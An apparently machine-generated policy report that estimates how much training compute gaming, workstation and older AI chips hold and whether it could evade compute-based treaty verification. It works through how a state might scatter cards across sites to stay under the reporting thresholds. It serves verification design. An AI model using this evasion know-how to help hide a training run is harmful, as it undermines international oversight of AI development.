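# Gaming GPUs, older AI chips and other untracked hardware: how much computing power they hold and whether it could be pooled to train AI

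## Chips, training runs and the two ways of tracking computing power

Training the most capable AI systems occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. These chips are expensive and only a few firms can make them, so researchers who study how states could verify a limit on AI training mostly propose tracking them. Their schemes cover accelerators, which are processors for AI or scientific work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. They usually leave out the graphics cards in gaming PCs and professional workstations, older accelerators, and clusters too small to report. This hardware can do the same arithmetic, but more slowly. Whether the omission matters depends on how much computing power the untracked hardware holds, how much of it anyone could pool to train a single model, and how much a worrying model needs.

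### What a training run does with chips

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. At each step, the chips calculate the model's guess at every next token (a word or a piece of one) in a batch of text. They then measure the error in those guesses, work out which way to move each parameter to reduce it, and move all the parameters slightly. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

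Nearly all the work in training an AI model is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or just under 10^25 FLOP. One H100 running at full speed would need about 320 years to do 10^25 FLOP.

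Developers use many chips for their memory as well as their speed. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the fast storage attached to the processor. Common training methods need about 16 bytes for every parameter, because the chips must store the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 200 billion parameters therefore needs 3.2 terabytes, the memory of 40 H100s, plus room for intermediate results. Developers split such a model across chips, which pass results to one another many times within each training step.

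Developers then run many copies of the divided model side by side on different text. After each step the copies have to pool their corrections, or they would turn into different models. One copy's corrections take up about as much space as the model, 400 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending that much data takes eight seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but 53 minutes over a home connection of one gigabit per second, and the next step cannot start until the transfer ends. Developers can send less data, with some drawbacks, but the slow transfers still make a thousand chips in a thousand houses much worse for training than a thousand chips in one data centre.

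### Peak speed, utilisation and H100-equivalents

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could do if it never stopped. The figure depends on how many bits each number takes up. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. Both are "dense" figures, which count only operations the chip performs. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Training runs can seldom use the sparse speed, and comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed introduces a factor-of-two error.

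Training runs fall well short of their chips' peak speed. Chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and when a machine fails, the run has to restart from its last saved state. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. Purpose-built clusters commonly reach something like 30% to 50%, while mismatched hardware on slow connections may do far worse.

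Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. This unit is not fully standardized, because peak speed depends on the number format used. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses 8-bit speed, which suits the newest chips. For older hardware, 16-bit speed is the better basis, since accelerators such as the V100 and A100 cannot calculate in 8-bit floating-point numbers. At 16 bits, one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion dense operations per second. The choice of format makes no difference for an H100 and little for any chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but it can change the count considerably for other chips.

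### Counting chips and finding buildings

Chip accounting means recording how many chips the factories made, who holds them and where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which organisations declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for, perhaps through a registry of individual chips, and a verifier checks that the declarations are true and complete. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists possible sources of evidence. Inspectors at a chip factory could estimate its maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, customs records would show unusual imports, and inspectors at data centres could match the identifiers on chips against the declared inventory. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity or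 algorithms because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little physical space.

Facility detection looks for the buildings where chips run. Wasil and colleagues describe satellite images that show cooling equipment, infrared images that show waste heat, and records of electricity use, from which an analyst can roughly estimate how many operations a site performs. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency already use satellite images to check what states tell them and to plan visits. However, Wasil and colleagues expect the energy method to catch only large violations without better instruments, and they list computing power spread over many smaller sites among the weaknesses of remote methods generally.

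Chip accounting subtracts the number of chips declared from the number made to find how many are missing, so leaving out any kind of chip creates a gap. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips because going lower could mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods. Their definition of a large cluster covers any collection with that much computing power under one owner's control, wherever the parts are. A big enough pool of gaming cards would therefore meet the definition, but a registry of high-end chips would not list any of the cards.

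Wasil and colleagues list older accelerators as a way to evade customs analysis. They also point out that advanced chips already in circulation lack the built-in tracking that some proposals depend on, and they suggest retrofitting the old chips or phasing them out.

The gap matters less for facility detection, at least when the hardware is in one place, because a hall full of gaming cards draws power and gives off heat as any other data center does. Scattered hardware is harder to track with either method.

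A verifier should worry a lot about one gap in an otherwise tight system if the gap is big enough to allow a training run. Baker and colleagues argue that a state bent on cheating will choose the route least likely to get it caught, so the weakest part of a regime roughly sets the odds of detection for the whole. They add that small violations of different kinds can combine. For instance, a state might do part of a run on untracked cards and the rest during unreported hours in a declared data centre. They suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the total that worries the parties.

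### How much capacity is meaningful

A few dozen gaming cards can train a small model, and none of these proposals is meant to stop that. A verifier therefore needs a rough idea of how large a pool must be to become a problem. Two reasonable markers are 10^25 operations, roughly where Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024, and 10^26, the figure in recent American state laws. Allowing 100 days to reach either total fits the "multiple months" that Baker and colleagues give as typical of frontier development.

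The sum for 10^25 is short. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 1.2 × 10^18 useful operations per second. At 30% utilisation the hardware must have a peak speed of 3.9 × 10^18, and dividing by 989 trillion gives about 3,900 H100-equivalents. The larger run needs ten times as many. Utilisation makes a great deal of difference:

| Utilisation | H100-equivalents for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | H100-equivalents for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
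|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 30% | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| 20% | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 10% | 11,700 | 117,000 |

Similarly, a pool half the size could do the job in twice the time, if its owner could keep it running and unnoticed for 200 days.

These numbers are small compared with what the leading companies have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one run at 30% utilisation, they would finish 10^25 operations in under six hours. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia had sold a total of over 13 million H100-equivalents by then. An accounting error of 0.1% in that total would be enough to hide three pools of 3,900. Verifying the 10^25 marker would therefore be demanding even with a perfect list of chip types.

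### Why the yardstick moves

The markers measure the amount of arithmetic used in training, but the worry behind a treaty is usually what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had generally been too high. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability. According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations.

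On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, and noted that the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first. One such proposal, Plan A, would allow algorithmic advances to become public because it assumes that every cluster able to exploit them is monitored. If frontier runs are smaller than Plan A's designers assumed, more of these clusters would be unmonitored.

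Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, used 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods could perhaps train an equal model with about 10^26. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but the reading of "most" is fair, and the disclosure does not show that a 10^25 run can now produce a frontier model.

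A frontier laboratory also needs more chips than a single training run requires. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments and generating synthetic training data use so much of it. Someone with an untracked pool large enough for only one run would lack the computing power to discover the methods that make the run efficient, and would have to get them from publications, leaks or theft.

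How fast does the cost of a given capability fall? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, and then modelled the score as

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is the gain in capability from more computing, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, whose members share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a fixed score therefore fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

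In the running example, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A 100-day run would need 39,000 H100-equivalents today, 6,500 in a year and about 1,100 in two. The number of operations needed would fall tenfold, the distance between the two markers, in roughly 15 months.

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Llama alone gives fivefold, Llama 2 gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, though Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that last figure. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, gives about ninefold. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, which it may not be. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little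 in small runs and more in large ones. If so, the computing power needed for a frontier capability should fall quickly at first and more slowly as the required run shrinks, and carrying the sixfold rate several years forward would exaggerate what a small pool can do.

There are signs that progress sped up in 2026, after Ho and colleagues published. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how badly OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. On their measure, that error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Multiplying the factor of six by seven would be a mistake, because larger runs also lower the error, and 机器之心 reports that an index of overall capability showed no matching acceleration.

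Given these trends and the growing supply of faster chips, Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of computing or capability. They would use it to oversee the most advanced AI, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. A treaty meant to prevent anyone from developing a particular capability would have to keep lowering its limit. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 39,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would have to fall to about 390 in a little over two and a half years, well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set out to verify.

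## Deciding which hardware counts as untracked

Hardware can be "untracked" in three ways. It may be out of scope, meaning no rule requires anyone to report it. It may be unlocated, meaning a rule covers it but the verifier does not know where it is. Or it may be uncounted, meaning nobody has a reliable total.

When Nvidia sells workstation cards in bulk to a named firm, it knows how many it shipped and to whom, so the cards are untracked only in the sense that a registry of data-centre accelerators would not cover them. One example is the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card from September 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*.

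Every serious proposal already covers accelerators, so a broader rule would not help to find the many whose location is unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large facilities accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

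Gaming GPUs come closest to being untracked. Market researchers estimate how many manufacturers ship, but nobody records how many still work or who owns them after they are resold. The same is true of older AI chips once their first owners sell them.

Treaty drafters can close a gap in scope by rewriting a definition. Chips whose location is unknown have to be found by investigators, and chips that haven't been counted need an estimate with realistic error bars. The word "untracked" is best kept for hardware outside a rule's scope, because the rule's text settles whether the hardware is covered. The rule also has to be named, since one rule can cover a card that another leaves out.

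### The American export line

The most detailed line in force comes from the US export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They rate a chip by its Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits its TPP is almost the same, because the doubled speed offsets the halved length. TPP therefore depends much less on the choice of number format than counts of H100-equivalents do.

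Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the rule that sorts chips into an upper and a lower category. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026) gives the thresholds as of May 2026. A chip is in the upper category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from matching one restricted chip by wiring together many small ones.

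Chips for other markets get easier treatment. If the maker neither designed nor marketed a chip for data centres, the density test does not matter, and a TPP below 4,800 takes the chip out of this control entirely. At 4,800 or above the chip needs a licence for China but qualifies for an exception. Nvidia's published speeds put the relevant chips here:

| Chip | Market | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
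| V100 | Data centre | 2,000 | Below the lines |
| A100 | Data centre | 4,992 | Licence needed |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | Exception available |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | Exception available |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation | About 6,700, if it matches the RTX 5090 | Exception available |
| H100 | Data centre | 15,824 | Licence needed |

The A100 dates from 2020 and has a lower TPP than either gaming card, but it cannot use the exception. So the label decides whether a chip in this range can use it. The label is less arbitrary than the TPP figures suggest, though. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products at 32 bits, which Nvidia's gaming cards do at half speed and the A100 does at full speed. TPP also leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, both of which favour the A100.

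The RTX PRO 5500's place in the table is less certain. *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, from Tom's Hardware, says the card uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, with the same number of active cores and comparable performance, but has 84 gigabytes of memory. A later article on the site calls the card fully compliant with American restrictions. If its TPP is 6,700, it could comply only through the exception or a licence. Alternatively, Nvidia may have slowed the card's matrix arithmetic to bring its TPP under 4,800, as it did with the RTX 4090 D, a version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 4,700.

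### What the exception leaves on record

An exporter using the exception for consumer and workstation cards needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment to China, under BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. The notice includes the card's TPP and performance density, the quantity and value of the planned sales, and a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed the product. BIS can then require a licence. If it doesn't object, one notice covers repeated shipments of the same item to the same buyer, up to the stated quantity and value. BIS's *License exceptions* guidance page still lists the procedure.

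The American government therefore learns about large legal sales before they happen. But the duty to notify applies only to exports and re-exports, and the companion exception, ACA, allows transfers within China without any notice. A notice records the first buyer, so if that buyer resells the card a month later, the government can lose track of it.

Neither exception applies where another part of the rules requires a licence. One such part covers chips bound for a supercomputer in China and, according to Compute Law Blog, can apply to chips below the usual performance thresholds. But it applies only if the seller knows about the supercomputer, which makes it a weak safeguard when a distributor sells cards in small batches.

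Accelerator exports now leave more records than gaming card exports. Since January 2026, BIS has considered direct exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. (Compute Law Blog lists the H100 as above these limits, but the chip is below both.) Applicants must name any remote users in restricted countries, and the final recipient must have procedures for checking its customers. Neither condition applies to a company buying gaming cards under the exception.

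*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues for keeping the marketing-based test for now because chip designers can work around any precise technical definition proposed so far. The RTX 4090 D supports that argument, since Nvidia needed to remove only about a tenth of the performance to get under a numerical limit. But the marketing test also has a flaw, because it fixes a card's status before anyone uses it. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops adding memory to gaming cards or rebuilding them to fit data-centre servers. Nvidia's driver licence forbids using these cards in data centres, but that doesn't help a verifier locate them.

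A treaty register would also have to record who holds chips, whereas export rules cover their movement. An American company can buy ten thousand RTX 5090s at home without telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A Chinese company that bought A100s in 2021 needed no licence, because the controls did not yet exist. Copying the export definitions into a treaty would therefore provide a list of chip types but no inventory of existing chips.

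### Lines around clusters

Some thresholds apply to a cluster's total computing power, so in principle a large number of weak chips can cross them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report it, if its machines were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The requirement applied to any kind of chip. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half that number at their 8-bit speed.

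This threshold was very high. A cluster just under it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 39 days at 30% utilisation, and one of 10^25 in four days. The order separately required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, but they did not have to report the smaller run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the threshold more than six thousand times lower. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. States would also have to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it has more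 computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

This definition includes gaming cards. The draft's "AI chips" may include hardware that people can repurpose effectively, and Scher and colleagues preferred to measure a cluster's total capacity because they see no clear line between AI chips and others. Measured by TPP, 38 RTX 5090s or 48 RTX 4090s are enough to cross the computing limit. Cards with a lot of memory reach the memory limit first. Sixteen RTX PRO 5500s have less than half the computing power of 16 H100s, but they count as a covered cluster because they have 1,344 gigabytes of memory.

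Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, which would close one of the main routes by which old accelerators become uncounted.

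Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. Running at 8 bits and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small owner could train permitted models but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also think a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, but say the technical body might have to lower it to eight.

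The two-year figure assumes that one small cluster works alone. A pool of 3,900 H100-equivalents, or 244 clusters of 16, would be enough for the 10^25 run in 100 days. If their owner linked the clusters for a single run, they would legally become one covered cluster, but an inspector who saw only one of them would find nothing that had to be registered.

The draft also places few controls on loose chips. States would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but there would be no general register of owners, partly because Scher and colleagues do not expect many unaccounted-for chips of that class to remain once clusters are registered. That is plausible for H100s, which mostly go into eight-chip servers in data centres, but much less so for gaming cards, most of which have never been part of a cluster. A customer could buy two RTX 5090s at a time and stay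 under the sales threshold.

### How verification papers justify their omissions

Baker and colleagues want verification to avoid consumer hardware. They equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, a ratio that matches the TPPs of the RTX 4090 and the H100, and treat this as a practical floor. The floor is a sensible limit on how far inspectors should reach into private life, and it is roughly twice the draft treaty's 16. But it is the size of a single cluster, so it doesn't show how many clusters of that size could exist or whether someone could combine them.

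Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would label certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as American export controls do. This leaves out most graphics cards made for other markets. They might also exclude data centres with few AI chips, but they worry that distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips complete a large run together, and that a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to try this. They conclude that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring. The same concern applies to the chips they exclude by type, at least if those chips can train together at a reasonable speed.

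Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leave to further research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Their discussion of monitoring inside declared facilities also excludes legacy chips, which lack built-in security features. They chose this scope based on what they could analyse, and they do not claim that the excluded hardware is harmless. They expect better hardware and training methods that need less communication to make it feasible to violate an agreement using consumer cards.

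Their exclusion also supports one of their more hopeful conclusions, that states could keep newly made chips from escaping control because accelerators depend on a very narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacked high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards need neither. The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 5500 use GDDR7, a more ordinary graphics memory, on a conventional circuit board. TSMC makes the processors for both cards, so an inspector there could still count them, but not by tracking advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, two of the checkpoints that make accelerators easy to follow.

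### What happens when the line moves

Suppose someone owns 9,200 RTX 5090s. By TPP, they equal about 3,900 H100s, which in theory is enough for the 10^25 run. At the precision that training usually needs, the owner would need about twice as many cards. The number a verifier learns about depends on the cluster-size threshold and how widely the owner scatters the cards.

Two other proposals fill the space between the executive order and the draft treaty. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of thresholds, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters from 10^17 operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would do so from 10^18. Counting each RTX 5090 at its top 16-bit speed of 419 trillion operations per second gives the following:

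| Cluster line | Most RTX 5090s in one cluster below the line | Sites needed to keep all 9,200 below it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (10^20) | 238,000 | 1 |
| Aguirre (10^18) | 2,386 | 4 |
| Miotti and colleagues (10^17) | 238 | 39 |
| Scher and colleagues (16 H100-equivalents) | 37 | 249 |

Under the executive order, the owner could have put every card in one hall without having to report anything. Aguirre's threshold would make that hall reportable, but the owner could avoid reporting by splitting the cards among four halls if the rule treated each as a separate cluster. To stay under the lowest threshold, the owner would need 249 sites, each with its own power, cooling, internet connection and someone to keep it running. If the cards were RTX PRO 5500s, the memory limit would allow only 15 per site, raising the number of sites to 614.

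Lowering the threshold also makes more work for the verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, the demand of roughly 10,000 H100s. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100s. Those figures cover only buildings that people already recognise as data centres. Millions of mid-sized commercial customers also normally draw about 0.1 megawatts.

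## Estimating the computing power of gaming and workstation cards

The size of a possible pool depends on how many cards exist and how fast they are. For each generation of cards, the sum is

H100-equivalents = cards shipped × share still working × speed per card ÷ speed of an H100

where both speeds are dense 16-bit figures. For example, a hundred million cards doing 50 trillion operations per second each would do 5 × 10^21 between them, and dividing by the H100's 989 trillion gives about 5 million H100-equivalents. Real figures turn out to be in the same region, though only the H100's speed is at all certain.

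### How many cards still work

Jon Peddie Research, an American market-research firm, publishes a quarterly count of the graphics cards that manufacturers ship for PCs. Most go into desktop computers, but TechPowerUp (2021) also lists workstations, servers and cryptocurrency-mining farms as destinations. Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million cards in 2025 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). They shipped 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than in the first (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), and 11.2 million in the third (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Shipments for the first nine months of 2026 therefore total about 35 million.

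The record for 2021 to 2024 is patchier. TechPowerUp gives 11.5 million and 12.7 million cards for the second and third quarters of 2021, and TechPowerUp (2024) gives 8.7 million and 9.5 million for the first two quarters of 2024. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives 8.1 million for the third quarter of 2024. These five quarters average about 10 million, which suggests 160 million cards over the four years. That brings the total since the start of 2021 to about 240 million. This total could easily be off by 10%, because the missing quarters include the end of a cryptocurrency-mining boom and the slump that followed.

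It is harder to estimate how many of these cards still work. Jon Peddie Research forecasts the "installed base", meaning the number of cards in use, but its forecasts have changed a lot. In late 2024 the firm expected 119 million by the end of 2028, and by mid-2026 it expected 193 million in 2030. The later forecast equals about four and a half years of the firm's expected shipments, which implies that a typical card stays in use for about that long. A treaty body should buy the firm's report, which includes installed-base figures and costs $3,000.

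A card can also leave the installed base while it still works. Gamers who upgrade may sell or store the old card, and a buyer who wanted computing power could use it. The estimates below therefore use three totals for working cards. The low total is 120 million, about the same as the lowest forecast. The middle total is 160 million, or two-thirds of the cards shipped since 2021. The high total is 240 million, which assumes that all of those cards still work.

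### Which cards they are

Shipment totals combine cards that have a fifth of an H100's computing power with cards that have almost none. The best public evidence on the mix comes from Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its PC game store. Steam (2026) lists the share of users with each common graphics chip in September 2026.

August is a better base for the estimate than September, when the survey results were unusual. That month, the share of users with Steam set to simplified Chinese rose by more than seven percentage points, and the share with an RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card, rose from 3.56% to 5.86%. By November the RTX 5070 was back at 3.68%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Its August share also fits the 3.01% that TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* (2026) gives for April. Steam publishes each card's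 change since the previous month, so an analyst can calculate the August shares by subtracting those changes from the September figures.

About 21% of the desktop cards named in the August survey are from Nvidia's newest series, the RTX 50. The RTX 40 series accounts for 20%, the RTX 30 series for 22% and the RTX 20 series for 6%. AMD made 15%. The remaining 16% are older or cheaper Nvidia cards with GTX or GT names, which lack the matrix units that do most of the computation in training.

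The survey covers only Steam users who choose to take part, so it misses most cards in offices, servers and mining farms. It may also undercount new cards. If 160 million cards work, the survey's August mix implies that 33 million of them are from the RTX 50 series. But manufacturers have shipped about 80 million cards of all kinds since that series went on sale in early 2025. Even if a third of those were AMD cards or older Nvidia models, the estimate would leave out 20 million RTX 50 cards. Some are probably in shops and warehouses, and others in computers that never run Steam. Counting all 20 million would add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

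### The speed that training can use

Nvidia's headline speeds are far too high for this purpose. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises "3352 AI TOPS", or 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that is a sparse speed for 4-bit numbers. Removing the sparsity halves it, and going from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers halves it twice more, which leaves 419 trillion. That makes the card worth 0.42 of an H100, whereas using the advertised speed would make it worth more than three.

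Training usually needs 32-bit sums, which halve the speed of Nvidia's gaming cards again but don't slow the H100. A 16-bit running total is too imprecise. In the standard 16-bit format, whole numbers above 2,048 go up in steps of two, so a computer that keeps adding 1 to a total gets stuck at 2,048.

*RTX 4090*, a specification page from the GPU-rental company Vast.ai, lists the card's speed as 330 trillion operations per second with 16-bit sums and 165 trillion with 32-bit sums. The card therefore equals a third of an H100 at the faster speed and a sixth at the slower one. Baker and colleagues' figure of 33 H100s for 100 high-end gaming cards matches the faster speed. At the slower speed, 100 RTX 4090s equal about 17 H100s.

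The slower figure is the better guide to training. Most developers train language models in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and Vast.ai lists only one bfloat16 speed for the card's matrix units, the one with 32-bit sums. A skilled programmer can recover some of the lost speed in the standard format by adding short runs of products at 16 bits and only the subtotals at 32.

For other recent Nvidia gaming cards, the speed of the matrix units can be calculated from the card's ordinary 32-bit speed. They do 16-bit arithmetic at twice the ordinary speed with 32-bit sums, and at four times the ordinary speed with 16-bit sums. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives ordinary speeds of 104.8 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 82.6 trillion for the RTX 4090, and multiplying these by four gives the 419 and 330 above. The rule also works for the RTX 30 series.

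Analysts should also avoid assuming that every card in a generation is as fast as the best one. Most people buy cheaper models, so the average RTX 50 card in the August mix is only a third as fast as the RTX 5090.

### The total

The table combines the three totals for working cards with Steam's August mix and the makers' published speeds, using 32-bit sums.

| Cards | Share of desktop cards | Average speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Low: 120 million cards | Middle: 160 million | High: 240 million |
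|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 50 | 21% | 68 | 1.7 million | 2.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Nvidia RTX 40 | 20% | 63 | 1.5 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Nvidia RTX 30 | 22% | 34 | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Nvidia RTX 20 | 6% | 32 | 0.2 million | 0.3 million | 0.5 million |
| AMD | 15% | 67 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
| Older or cheaper Nvidia | 16% | 5 | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 0.2 million |
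| **Total H100-equivalents** | | | **5.6 million** | **7.5 million** | **11.3 million** |

With 16-bit sums, the totals nearly double, to about 10, 13 and 20 million. They don't fully double because AMD's newer cards already run at full speed with 32-bit sums. The choice between 16-bit and 32-bit sums therefore changes the estimate about as much as going from the lowest to the highest guess of how many cards survive.

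The average speed in the table is about 46 trillion operations per second, close to the 50 trillion in the opening example. Discarded cards have little effect on the total because the oldest cards are the most likely to have been discarded and contribute the least. Removing every GTX and RTX 20 card would lower the middle total by about 6%.

### Workstation cards, laptops and other devices

Workstation cards are in the shipment figures, but few show up on Steam. They can also be faster than gaming cards with the same chip, since Nvidia has usually let them add at 32 bits without slowing down. China has reportedly ordered three million or more RTX PRO 5500s. Three million of these cards would hold about 640,000 H100-equivalents if they slow down for 32-bit sums as the RTX 5090 does, or 1.3 million if they keep their full speed. That is about 2% of the middle estimate of working cards, but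 it would add between 8% and 17% to the middle estimate of total computing power. The shipment figures can include few of these cards because the model is so new.

Laptops need a separate estimate, because their makers solder the graphics chip to the main board and Jon Peddie Research counts only separate cards. In the August survey, Nvidia laptop chips were nearly a quarter as common as desktop cards. That suggests about 38 million laptop chips, which would add roughly a million H100-equivalents at a typical 25 trillion operations per second each. Using the desktop RTX 5090's speed for the laptop version would overstate it about twofold. According to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, the laptop version has 10,496 processing cores, against 21,760 in the desktop card, and its speed varies by more than a quarter depending on the laptop's power limit.

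Game consoles add little usable computing power. A PlayStation 5 does about 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 48 of them match one H100 in theoretical speed, but Sony controls what software they run. "AI PCs" contain a small processor for running AI models. Microsoft requires this processor to do at least 40 trillion operations per second for its Copilot+ label, which is a fiftieth of the H100's 8-bit speed. These processors mostly work on whole numbers, which suit running a trained model much better than training one.

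### How the cards compare with AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because data centres take months to install new chips. Nvidia made more than 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest.

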